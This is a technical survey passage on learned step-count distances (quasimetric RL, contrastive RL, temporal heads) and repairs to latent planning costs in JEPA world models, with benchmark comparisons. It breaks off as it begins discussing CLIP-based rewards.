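The neighbourhood graph that You and colleagues built uses the positions of the latents but not the order of the frames in each recording. That order is useful because, if an agent once got from one situation to another in 30 steps, the second can't be much more than 30 steps from the first, however different the two pictures look. Several methods learn a distance from such timings. A planner can minimise this distance, and a policy can be rewarded for how much each action reduces it.

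### What the distance should equal

Let d*(s, g) be the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to get from state s to goal g. If every step costs 1 until the agent arrives, its return is minus the number of steps, so

V*(s, g) = −d*(s, g)

where V* is the goal-conditioned value, the best expected return for an agent told to reach g. The distance d* is never negative, and it is 0 from any state to itself. It also obeys the triangle inequality for any third state w:

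d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g)

The agent can always go to w first and then on to g, and the best policy can't be slower than that, so d* obeys the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary distance, d* may differ by direction. A distance that allows this but still obeys the triangle inequality is called a quasimetric. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse, that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some environment. Quasimetrics are therefore exactly the right set of functions to search.

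The result depends on the policy being optimal. A mediocre policy might go quickly from A to B when told to reach B, and from B to C when told to reach C, but wander when told to reach C from A. Its step counts then break the triangle inequality.

A symmetric distance has to use the same number for both directions between two states, even when the step counts differ. Suppose that an agent can go from A to B in 1 step through a one-way door, but has to return through a corridor that takes 5 steps, through C, D, E and F. The agent can walk the corridor in either direction. The symmetric distance between A and B with the smallest squared error is 3, the average of 1 and 5.

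| State | Steps to A | Steps from A | Best symmetric distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent at B that wants to return to A has to walk to C and then to D. The symmetric distance stays at 3 the whole way, so neither step looks like progress.

### Regression on the frame gap

The simplest way to learn a step count is to pick two frames from the same recording and train a small network m to predict how many steps separate them:

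L = E[(m(zᵢ, zⱼ) − |tᵢ − tⱼ|)²]

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the latents of the two frames and tᵢ and tⱼ are their time steps. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on LeWorldModel's frozen latents, with a variant of this loss that grows more slowly for large errors. They used it as the planner's cost in TwoRoom. When they sampled short and long gaps between frames equally often, up to the full length of a recording, the agent reached 97.5% of goals. With pairs at most 50 steps apart it reached only 35%, because planning required distances longer than any in the training pairs.

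A network that minimises squared error learns the average number of steps between two states in the data, including detours. If one recording gets from s to g in 10 steps and another takes 40, the network learns 25, although an agent could do it in 10. The network underestimates very long distances, because both frames in a training pair must come from the same recording, so no label is longer than a recording.

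The label |tᵢ − tⱼ| is also symmetric, so this method would learn the flat stretch in the one-way-door table if the data contained both directions equally often. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li et al., 2026) keeps the order of the frames. Its network takes a starting latent, a target latent and a budget of h steps, and predicts whether the agent can reach the target within h steps. The label is 1 if h is at least the recorded gap and 0 otherwise. A label of 0 can be wrong because the data may be missing a shorter route, and Li, Li and colleagues warn that the labels are only a proxy for true reachability.

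### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from random pairs. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used it to learn how likely an action is to lead to a goal. Each example starts with a state s and the action a taken there. The positive partner g⁺ is a state from later in the same trajectory, with nearer states more likely to come up. The negative partner g⁻ is a later state from some other random point in the data. Training maximises

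log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ squashes any number into the range 0 to 1, and the critic f is the inner product of one vector for the state and action and another for the goal. The critic is a classifier, and a perfect classifier's output is the share of positives among all the examples that look like this one. Solving for f gives

f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

The critic's value is the log of a ratio. The numerator is the discounted probability of being at g at some later time after taking action a in state s, and the denominator is the base rate, or how often g appears in the data. If g makes up 2% of what follows one action and 0.5% of the data overall, the critic's value is log 4, or about 1.39. For another action that leads to g twice as often, it is log 8, or about 2.08. The base rate is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect which one looks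 best. It does affect comparisons across goals, because a rarer goal gets a higher score for the same discounted probability.

The critic's score is related to the number of steps to the goal. Suppose the recorded behaviour always visits g exactly once, k steps after taking action a in state s. Then p(g | s, a) is proportional to γᵏ, and f* is a constant minus k · log(1/γ). With a discount of 0.99, each extra step lowers the score by about 0.01.

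But the probability depends on the behaviour that produced the data. If that behaviour rarely went from s to g, the score is low even if g is close to s. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning can recover the distance under this behaviour but not the optimal distance. Eysenbach and colleagues partly get around this by alternating between training the critic, improving the policy and collecting new data, so the behaviour being scored keeps improving. With a fixed set of recordings, the method gets only one round of improvement.

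Contrastive learning benefits from very deep networks when the agent can collect its own data. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Kevin Wang, Ishaan Javali and colleagues, 2025) increased the depth from the usual handful of layers to as many as 1,024 and reported gains of 2 to 50 times on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. These gains aren't comparable with results on fixed recordings, where the agent can't collect more data.

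### Quasimetric learning

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), the method that Wang, Torralba and colleagues introduced, aims for the optimal distance directly. It trains a quasimetric d to

maximise E[d(s, g)] over random pairs of states, subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the gap between them equals that chain's length. In the earlier example, s and g had one recorded route of 10 steps and another of 40. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) can't exceed the length of either route, so maximising it gives exactly 10 and the longer route has no effect. A route can also combine several recordings. If one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, the triangle inequality limits d(A, C) to their combined length.

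All this requires a network that can't violate the triangle inequality. One simple way to ensure it is to encode each state as a vector and add up only the coordinates that decrease on the way to the goal:

d(x, y) = Σᵢ max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ)

This formula can represent the one-way door. With A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 5), the distance from A to B is 1 and the distance from B to A is 5. QRL uses a more flexible formula, the interval quasimetric embedding, which can approximate any quasimetric. Wang and colleagues prove that QRL recovers the optimal distance given perfect optimisation and enough data.

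They tested each component on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Gravity makes its movements highly asymmetric. They divided the car's position and speed into 160 bins each, so that they could calculate the true distances, and recorded the movements of a car that acted at random. The table shows how well each method then reached nine target states, where 100 is the score of an agent that knows the dynamics perfectly.

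| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric Euclidean distance | 73.3 |
| Contrastive RL | 53.8 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric critic | 72.3 |
| Q-learning (a standard value-learning method) | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric | 85.5 |
| Best plan using recorded transitions only | 75.9 |

Using a symmetric distance lowered the score by 12 points. It made no difference for the single goal of reaching the top of the hill, where both versions scored about 96, so a test with only that goal would have missed the problem. Contrastive RL's learned values mostly resembled those of the random driver that produced the data, and its score varied widely between runs. Q-learning with a quasimetric did as well as QRL, so the quasimetric form of the value function explains most of the gain on this task. On simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, however,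 a similar combination did far worse than QRL.

The learned distance also helps a planner. On a set of two-dimensional mazes with random goals, a planner that used the exact dynamics averaged 21.5 points, and the same planner with QRL's learned values averaged 60.7. But a policy trained on those values scored 162.9, so the planner used the distance much less effectively than the policy did.

QRL can also include a world model. Wang and colleagues train the predictor with the quasimetric itself instead of the squared difference between latents. If the predicted latent and the true next latent are within δ steps of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality guarantees that their distances to any goal differ by at most δ steps. Squared error doesn't give this guarantee. The guarantee covers only prediction errors, so the learned distance itself could still be wrong.

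### Euclidean distance in a trained latent space

Some methods keep the ordinary Euclidean distance and train the encoder e so that this distance approximates the step count:

V(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Seohong Park, Tobias Kreiman and Sergey Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, learned such an encoder. A Hilbert space is a generalisation of ordinary Euclidean space to any number of dimensions, and in practice the latent is just a vector. Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, applied the idea to the encoder of a world model. For a recorded step from s to s′, the error is

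δ = −1 + γ V(s′, g) − V(s, g)

before the goal, and training minimises δ², multiplied by τ when δ is positive and by 1 − τ when it is negative. With τ close to 1, the value moves towards the best outcomes in the data, an approach known as expectile regression. If half the recorded continuations imply 10 steps to go and half imply 40, the average is 25, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate is 13. Unlike regression on the frame gap, this loss also lets information pass between recordings, since V(s′, g) can draw on any recording that reached a state like s′.

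The discount γ makes the cost nearly flat far from the goal. With γ = 0.99, the cost is 9.6 at 10 steps from the goal, 95.1 at 300 steps and 95.6 at 310 steps. Moving ten steps closer from 310 therefore changes the cost by only 0.5, which is easily lost in the network's errors. Destrade and colleagues suspect this is one reason why their learned distances were poor for far-apart states.

The table compares the success rates of the Euclidean distance and a quasimetric, using the same loss and planner. The tests used two-room environments where the wall and door move between episodes, and small mazes with layouts that were not in the training data.

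| Cost used for planning | Two rooms, small steps | Two rooms, large steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between latents trained only for prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Learned Euclidean distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Learned quasimetric | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The quasimetric did better even in the rooms, where every route takes the same number of steps in both directions. Destrade and colleagues attribute this to the quasimetric being more expressive. Euclidean distance cannot represent some sets of step counts, even symmetric ones. For example, four spots might surround a pillar, with neighbours 1 step apart and opposite spots 2 steps apart. In a Euclidean space, a point at distance 1 from each of two opposite spots must lie exactly halfway between them, so the other two spots would both have to be at that midpoint, although they are 2 steps apart. Each test used only 80 mazes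 or 200 rooms, so the small differences in the table mean little.

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns a Euclidean distance of this kind from video of people. They trained an image encoder on a large collection of first-person recordings of daily activities, treating later frames in a clip as goals for earlier ones. The loss pulls the first frame and the goal frame together, and a one-step consistency condition spaces out the frames in between. The loss doesn't require action labels, so VIP can train on ordinary video. A robot then receives a reward for each step that brings its camera image closer to a goal image in the frozen embedding. Successors of VIP accept a sentence as the goal. The distance is symmetric, and it reflects how long tasks take a human hand, so it may be small between a closed jar and an open one even if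 the robot's gripper can't turn the lid.

### How the methods compare on OGBench

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings without rewards. It has 85 datasets, mostly from simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks. In the mazes, the agent is a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. The "navigate" recordings show long trips between random places. The "stitch" recordings show only trips of at most four maze cells, so the agent has to combine up to eight of them to reach a test goal. The "teleport" maze contains holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end.

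The table gives the percentage of test goals reached. GCIQL learns values by expectile regression with an unrestricted network. HIQL is similar but chooses intermediate goals.

| Task | Contrastive RL | QRL | HIQL | GCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze, navigate | 39 | 86 | 58 | 34 |
| Point, large maze, stitch | 0 | 84 | 13 | 31 |
| Point, teleport maze, navigate | 24 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
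| Ant, large maze, navigate | 83 | 75 | 91 | 34 |
| Ant, large maze, stitch | 11 | 18 | 67 | 7 |
| Ant, teleport maze, navigate | 53 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| Ant, large maze, navigate, camera images only | 84 | 0 | 53 | 4 |
| Humanoid, large maze, navigate | 24 | 5 | 49 | 2 |
| Robot arm, move one cube | 19 | 5 | 15 | 68 |

Contrastive RL does badly when the agent has to stitch trips together, because by definition it treats a start and a goal that never occur in the same recording as unrelated. QRL handles stitching almost perfectly with the point but fails with the ant. A likely reason is that the triangle inequality joins two recordings only where they pass through the same state. Two recordings of the point often do, but two ants in the same spot usually have their legs in different positions, so the network also has to learn that those two states are close.

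QRL assumes a deterministic world, and the teleport results show what happens when that assumption is false. Suppose a hole leads to exits that are 2, 20 and 200 steps from the goal, with equal probability. Entering it takes 1 step, so the true expected distance is 1 + 74 = 75 steps. But the data contain a transition from the hole to the best exit, and QRL limits the distance between them to 1 step. The learned distance from the hole to the goal is then at most 3 steps, as if the agent could choose the best exit, so the agent prefers the hole to a safe walk of 30 steps. Expectile regression without a separate estimate for each action has the same bias, which Park and colleagues also see in HIQL. They find contrastive RL generally more robust, since its probabilities reflect how often each outcome occurs.

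QRL's score of 0 is the most worrying entry for an agent that sees only camera images. But Wang and colleagues got good results with QRL from images on simple robot-arm tasks, where the agent collected its own data, so image input alone doesn't rule the method out. Contrastive RL performed almost as well from images as from exact coordinates, perhaps because its loss was designed for learning representations.

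OGBench's goals are complete states, including the position of every joint, so, like a goal photograph, they specify more than the task requires. Even a distance that counts steps correctly doesn't fix this. Park and colleagues provide versions of the tasks where the goal lists only the relevant quantities, such as the ant's position.

### Newer quasimetric methods

Later research has mostly tried to combine contrastive learning's reliability with QRL's ability to find shortest paths. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) starts from distances learned from whole trajectories, as contrastive RL does, and imposes the triangle inequality, along with consistency conditions on actions. These constraints are meant to turn distances under the recorded behaviour into optimal distances.

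Another line of work adds constraints to QRL. Its original constraint applies only to steps that appear in the recordings, so the network has to guess how the distance changes along any other movement. EikHiQRL, a 2026 method, requires the distance to change at a rate of exactly 1 at every state, which assumes that the agent can move equally fast in all directions. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, replace that assumption with an estimate from the data. Their method, ReQRL, fits a linear model of how actions change the state and uses it to work out the set R of displacements the agent could achieve in k steps. It then requires

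max over δ in R of [ −∇d(s, g) · δ ] = 1

where ∇d is the direction in which the distance grows fastest. In words, the best possible move over k steps should reduce the distance by exactly one unit, where a unit is k steps. A second condition stops the distance from falling in the direction of a wall.

Using k steps instead of one matters for vehicles because a car can't move sideways instantly, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse to end up beside where it started. In a maze with a simulated car and short recorded trips, ReQRL reached 45% of goals on the largest map, compared with 5% for EikHiQRL.

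The next table shows success rates on other mazes that require stitching or learning from random exploration. GAS builds a graph to connect recordings.

| Task | Contrastive RL | QRL | EikHiQRL | GAS | ReQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 59 | 60 | 71 | 81 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 41 | 72 | 67 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 6 | 3 | 63 | 82 | 89 |
| Ant, large maze, random exploration | 0 | 0 | 9 | 92 | 83 |

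The fairest comparison is between ReQRL and EikHiQRL, which share a network design and both split the task into intermediate goals. QRL doesn't use intermediate goals, so its distance explains at most part of its deficit. The collision counts are more direct evidence that ReQRL's distance takes walls into account. In the random-exploration task, the ant touched a wall on 1% of time steps with ReQRL, 11% with EikHiQRL and 19% with QRL.

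ReQRL achieves this using information that a learned world model wouldn't have. Yamada and colleagues calculate the distance from a few coordinates they chose as relevant to the goal, and they find the walls by marking on a grid which positions appear in the recordings. Using these coordinates probably also helps with stitching, because two ants in the same place then count as being in the same state. To apply the method to LeWorldModel's latent, which consists of 192 unlabelled numbers, an engineer would first have to find the position in them, for instance with a probe, and decide that the goal is about position.

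Every method in this family depends on what the recordings cover. In TwoRoom, Li, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% when the training pairs for the regression on frame gaps lacked coverage of the doorway, and 100% when coverage was balanced. QRL is particularly vulnerable because its objective pushes apart any two states that no recorded route connects. That is correct if no route exists, but the loss is the same if a route exists and nobody took it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent explore where the learned distance between two states is small but the data contain no short route between them.

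## Making a planner's latent cost follow progress on the task

Squared latent distance weights every dimension of the latent equally, so it can mislead a planner even when the latent contains all the information the task requires.

Suppose that one number in a latent is a block's position along a table multiplied by 0.1, and that 50 other numbers are unrelated to the task and each have a variance of 1. If the block's positions in two frames are 10 units apart, the first number adds (0.1 × 10)² = 1 to the squared distance between the two latents. Each irrelevant number adds 2 on average, because the difference between two independent values with variance 1 has variance 2. Together the irrelevant numbers add about 100, give or take 20, and that variation hides the block's contribution of 1. A linear probe can still recover the position exactly by multiplying the first number by 10 and ignoring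 the rest.

Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, studied this problem in LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. (JEPA models predict latents instead of pixels.) They call a direction's average contribution to the squared distance its metric leverage, which equals twice the variance of the latents along that direction. In their proof, m task coordinates with variance 1 enter the latent scaled by α, alongside n irrelevant ones. The correlation between squared latent distances and squared task distances is then

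ρ = 1 / √(1 + n / (m·α⁴))

With one task coordinate, 50 irrelevant ones and α = 0.1, the correlation is about 0.0014, although a linear probe recovers the task coordinate perfectly.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether this imbalance affects planning, using three LeWorldModel checkpoints in TwoRoom. They fitted a linear probe for the dot's position and split each candidate's difference from the goal latent into the part the probe uses and the rest. The first part made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared distance. Planning reached 90.8% of goals when it used that part alone, and 1.7% when it used either the rest or the full distance.

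The other 99% can't be random noise, as it was in the worked example, because the dot's position determines the whole TwoRoom image. It probably consists of other functions of the position that rise and fall as the dot moves, so they give no steady direction towards the goal.

### Latent distance at long range

Singh measured the problem on a LeWorldModel he had trained himself. In TwoRoom, the planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. He first checked the predictor by running it 75 steps ahead along recorded actions, three times the planner's 25-step horizon. Its error was still only 19% of the error from assuming nothing moves.

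He then compared latent distance with true distance for pairs of known positions.

| True distance between two positions | Average latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Latent distance hardly rises beyond 80 units from the goal, and beyond 120 it falls, so moving away from the goal can lower the cost. The fall is only about 4%, and the flatness probably does more harm. If all distant positions have nearly the same cost, small irregularities determine which plan the planner chooses. Of the 37 failed attempts at far goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they had started.

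Singh found a similar pattern in the weights that the LeWorldModel team released. Across four checkpoints, those whose latent distance ranked positions better also reached more far goals, from 14% for the worst to 80% for the best. He adds that success was higher where prediction was less accurate, but his figures don't quite support this, since the released weights predict less accurately than his main model (a one-step error of 0.410 against 0.116) and also plan worse (14% against 26%). The four checkpoints differ in several training settings and have one seed each, so comparing them can't establish what causes a good or bad distance.

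### Replacing the cost and freezing the model

If the latent contains the necessary information, an engineer can leave the encoder and predictor alone and change only the formula that scores candidates. The neighbourhood-graph cost of You and colleagues is one such replacement. Singh tried two others, on a laptop without a graphics card:

- **Decoded position:** He fitted a linear probe on 350 images with known positions. The planner then minimised the distance between the decoded position of the imagined latent and that of the goal.
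- **Temporal head:** He trained a step-count network by regression on frame gaps and used its prediction as the cost. This requires no positions.

The table compares these costs on the same 50 goals at each distance. The third column shows how much higher each cost is for two positions on opposite sides of the wall than for two positions in the same room with the same straight-line distance between them.

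| Cost | Correlation with straight-line distance | Extra cost across the wall | Goals 25 steps away | Goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.43 | −4% | 94% | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| Temporal head | 0.82 | +24% | 98% | 98% |

The temporal head is worse than the probe at estimating straight-line distance, but it reached more of the far goals. Singh's explanation is that a planner needs reachability, and the wall test supports this because only the temporal head assigns a higher cost to crossing the wall. However, the gap between 88% and 98% is five goals out of 50 and could be partly chance. Most of the improvement came from a cost that ignores the wall and keeps rising with distance.

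Li, Wang and colleagues' trajectory reachability metrics use the same idea as the temporal head. The researchers tested these metrics on 100 far goals, half of them in the agent's own room, with a limit of 50 steps. Success rose from 7.0% to 96.7%, averaged over three checkpoints. The head's training data excluded every recording that contained a test start or goal. The squared distance reached only 10% of the goals in the agent's own room, so it fails at long range even without a wall in the way.

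The most useful control was a head with the same design, trained on the same pairs of frames but with the step counts shuffled among the pairs. It reached 0% of goals on every checkpoint, so the improvement depends on the timing information and not on adding a trained network to the planner. The method also raised PLDM's success from 32.7% to 84.0%.

They also checked that the head changed the planner's choices as intended. For each goal they drew 300 candidate plans, ran them all in the simulator and found the one that ended closest to the goal along a walkable route. On one checkpoint, that plan was on average 32% of the way down the ranking by squared distance and 4% of the way down the ranking by the temporal head.

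The gains were much smaller on Push-T. Combining the squared distance with a head trained on the true task state raised success from 40.0% to 52.7% for goals 50 steps away, and from 16.0% to 22.0% for goals 75 steps away. With the new cost, the planner chose plans that ended closer to the goal, but the agent still had to push the block accurately. In TwoRoom, both the squared distance and a head trained on true route lengths failed after the researchers turned the wall from vertical to horizontal.

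### A better head that planned worse

Singh's results reversed when he repeated the test on the released LeWorldModel weights. For goals 100 steps away, the decoded position reached 70%, the temporal head 34% and the squared distance 14%.

He attributes this to the same mismatch between encoded and imagined latents that affects reward heads, since he trained the temporal head only on encoded frames. On his own model, switching to imagined latents raised the head's average error only from 12.5 to 12.9 steps. On the released weights, whose predictor is less accurate, the error rose from 10.4 to 18.0 steps.

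But he got the 34% after retraining the head on imagined latents as well, which cut its error on them to 8.2 steps. By that measure, the retrained head was more accurate than the one that reached 98% on his own model, so the mismatch in training data can't be the whole explanation. He measured the error along recorded actions, but the planner scores thousands of unrecorded action sequences. The head may be much less accurate on those, which could explain the 34%. Singh recommends the linear cost when the predictor is inaccurate, because a linear map's error grows more gradually on unfamiliar latents.

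### An adapter that learns outwards from the goal

Mylonas and Spyropoulos collected new experience to repair the cost. Their method relies on the fact that latent distance usually works close to the goal. They used a frozen image encoder, I-JEPA, and trained a small network, the adapter, to transform its latents before the planner compares them. The adapter initially changes nothing, so the planner starts with the ordinary latent distance. Training then proceeds in stages:

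1. Start the agent in a narrow region around each of several goals, let it plan, and record what happens.
2. In the attempts that succeeded, treat later frames as closer to the goal than earlier ones, after removing loops.
3. Train the adapter to give the later frame the lower cost. For an earlier frame e, a later frame l and a margin m, the loss is max(0, m + c(l) − c(e)), where c is the adapted distance to the goal.
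4. Repeat with the updated adapter, then widen the starting region.

Some training pairs also come from failed attempts. The method gives a frame from a failed attempt a better rank if its latent is close to latents from several successful routes.

In a two-room environment called DotWall, the adapter raised success on 50 test cases from 54% to 98% and solved every case that the original distance had solved. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 82% to 96%. Both tests used new goals but kept the walls where they had been in training. When Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved DotWall's wall and doorway, the share of position pairs that the cost ordered correctly by route length rose from 71.9% to 85.8%, but they didn't run the planner on these layouts.

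In DotWall, the method took 6,121 attempts, and the experimenters had to be able to place the agent at chosen distances from each goal. The dot's position has only two coordinates, and covering all the arrangements of a robot arm and several blocks could take far more attempts.

### Retraining the model so that plain distance works

A separate cost network can introduce its own errors. The alternative is to train the encoder or predictor so that ordinary latent distance ranks situations correctly.

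Destrade and colleagues train the encoder with a step-count loss so that the latent cost follows progress on the task. Their results depended heavily on how they combined this loss with others. The quasimetric version did best when they trained the encoder on the step-count loss first and then fitted the predictor. Training the two together lowered its success by 10, 11 and 20 points on their three sets of tests. With the Euclidean distance, adding a penalty against collapse also lowered success on all three, possibly because the penalty spreads the latents out in directions unrelated to progress.

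Li, Li and colleagues did combine the losses successfully, in a method called RC-aux. They replaced LeWorldModel's one-step prediction loss with a multi-step loss, in which the predictor works from its own earlier output. They also trained their reachability network on both encoded and imagined latents. The same pair of frames appears in training with different step budgets, so the network can't succeed just by recognising that two frames come from the same recording.

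The planner can then reduce the cost of plans that pass through a state from which the goal seems reachable:

C = C₀ · max(m, 1 − λR)

C₀ is the ordinary squared distance, R is the network's highest estimate along the plan of the probability that the goal is within the remaining steps, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and m is a small minimum. With λ = 0.5, a plan with C₀ = 10 and R = 0.9 has a cost of 5.5. A plan with C₀ = 8 and R = 0.1 ends closer to the goal in latent space but has a cost of 7.6, so the planner chooses the first plan.

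RC-aux raised success from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall, another task in which the agent has to get around a barrier. It also beat its matched LeWorldModel control on TwoRoom, Reacher and the cube task, but not on Push-T, where all versions already did well.

Hu and colleagues' method, SCALE, trains the encoder to match latent distances with distances in the task's own variables, such as a block's position and angle. At each training step, it samples pairs of frames and adds the loss

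L = 1 − correlation(squared latent distances, squared task distances)

The simulator supplies the task variables during training, but the planner uses only images. As a control, Hu and colleagues trained a model to predict the same variables from the latent without changing how latent distances should behave. The table gives success rates averaged over five planner settings and two training runs.

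| Task | LeWorldModel | Control: predict the variables | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| TwoRoom | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 | 90.4 |

The control made the variables highly readable but barely changed the match between latent and task distances from LeWorldModel's. SCALE improved on LeWorldModel in every task, but its target is straight-line distance, so its loss does not train the encoder to account for the wall in TwoRoom.

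DINO-WM shows that a planner needs more than a latent distance that tracks task distance. On Push-T, its latent distances had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the task distances, against 0.13 for LeWorldModel, yet it succeeded less often. Its prediction error on that task was eight times as large as LeWorldModel's. Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate, but the bound is very loose. Even with perfect predictions and 300 candidates, the correlation must exceed 0.999 for the bound to guarantee a plan within one standard deviation of the best.

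The encoder can also stay frozen while the predictor learns to produce outcomes whose costs are better ranked. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) trained a predictor on more than 60 hours of recordings from six kinds of wheeled and walking robots and similar platforms. The researchers added noise of three different strengths to the recorded actions and calculated how far each altered path strayed from the original. The loss trained the predictor to give higher costs to paths that strayed farther, because CEM relies on this order.

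With one encoder, the added loss reduced the average heading error from 9.1° to 7.6°. A contrastive loss, which pushed all the wrong action sequences away equally, raised it to 13.8°. These figures measure how closely the plan matched the recorded path, which is also what the ranking loss trains for, rather than how often the planner succeeded. The tests on a physical robot were demonstrations. The altered paths also have no recorded frames, so the data cannot confirm that the predictor's latents for them are correct.

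### When a better readout doesn't raise success

In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) found that making the task variables more readable doesn't always help. They started with the benchmark's success test, which in a cube-stacking task requires the robot's hand to end within 2 cm of its goal position. A linear probe on LeWorldModel's latents typically estimated the hand's position with an error of 3.2 cm, so they trained the model with an additional linear head that predicts the quantities in the success test from both encoded and imagined latents. They discarded the head after training, and the planner used the ordinary latent distance.

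Training on the hand's position reduced the probe's error to 0.14 cm, but models trained on the hand alone, or on the cube alone, were no better at stacking than the original. Training on both raised stacking success by about 5 points, from 30.1%. Training on the full set of quantities also raised success by 3.5 points on Push-T and 3.4 points on moving a cube, but made no clear difference on a coffee machine task. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the readout improved but success fell.

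This result seems to conflict with Singh's, where a probe raised success from 26% to 88%, because the two studies used the readout differently. Singh's planner minimises the distance between decoded positions, so the probe's weights are part of the cost. Hara and Suzuki's planner never uses the head. During training, the head can amplify a faint coordinate, as in the worked example, and predict it correctly even though that coordinate still adds almost nothing to the latent distance. Hu and colleagues' control has the same weakness.

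Hara and Suzuki also tested under different conditions, with every goal 25 steps away and no mazes or walls. Singh's decoded position didn't help at that distance either. Singh's latents already gave the dot's position to within 2 units on average, and the problem was how much weight it received. Hara and Suzuki's latents were too imprecise for the task to begin with. Stacking also depends on grasping and contact, and a better cost alone can't fix problems with those.

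The V-JEPA 2 failure remains unexplained. A frozen encoder can't rearrange its latents, so the loss has fewer ways to help. But with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, the same loss raised stacking success by 7.1 points when it supervised the hand and lowered it by 7.7 points when it supervised the cube. Supervising only part of the success test can therefore make the planner worse.

### The supervision each repair needs

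The repairs require different information, and some of it is hard to obtain outside a simulator.

| Repair | What changes | Supervision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded position (Singh) | Cost | True positions for a few hundred frames | TwoRoom; 50 goals per test, one seed per checkpoint |
| Temporal head (Singh; Li, Wang and colleagues) | Cost | Time order of recorded frames | Mainly TwoRoom; three seeds in the larger study |
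| Expanding adapter (Mylonas and Spyropoulos) | Cost | Success signal, time order, control over starting positions | Two toy mazes; 50 cases each |
| Value-guided encoder (Destrade and colleagues) | Encoder | Time order | Two-room environments and small mazes |
| RC-aux (Li, Li and colleagues) | Encoder and predictor, optionally the cost | Time order | Five simulated control tasks |
| SCALE (Hu and colleagues) | Encoder | True task variables during training | Five simulated tasks; two training runs |
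| Ranking loss (Chahe and colleagues) | Predictor | Recorded actions and the paths they produce | Real navigation recordings; errors against recorded paths |
| Success-test loss (Hara and Suzuki) | Encoder and predictor, or the predictor alone | True values of the quantities in the success test | Five simulated tasks; one seed per model in the main results |

The largest gains were in toy environments where a dot moves around a wall. On tasks with contact, the repairs mostly added 2 to 13 points. Hara and Suzuki's 2,000 paired trials per comparison show that two particular trained models differ, but not how much the gain would vary across training runs.

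Time order is the easiest supervision to get, because every recording has it, but training on it counts whatever the recorded agent did as progress. It also doesn't show which parts of a goal photograph matter.

True task variables can resolve this ambiguity. An engineer who lists a block's position and leaves out the robot's arm specifies that the goal concerns the block. Hu and colleagues chose a small set of variables by hand, dropping velocities and redundant coordinates. Hara and Suzuki took theirs from the success test. In their cube task, where only the cube counts, supervising the hand made no difference. Both methods need the chosen variables in the training data, and the choice becomes part of the model's weights. The user can still swap the goal photograph afterwards, but changing which parts of it matter requires more training.

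## Rewards from image-text similarity and vision-language models

An embedding-similarity reward scores how well a camera frame fits a written goal, such as "the red block is in the bin". The scoring model is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which learns to match images with text from large collections of captioned pictures. An engineer can therefore use one without labelling robot data.

### A reward from CLIP

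The simplest of these rewards uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both output vectors in the same space. It learns contrastively, with each picture and its own caption as a matching pair. The reward for an observation o and a sentence l is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

r(o, l) = e_image(o) · e_text(l) / (‖e_image(o)‖ · ‖e_text(l)‖)

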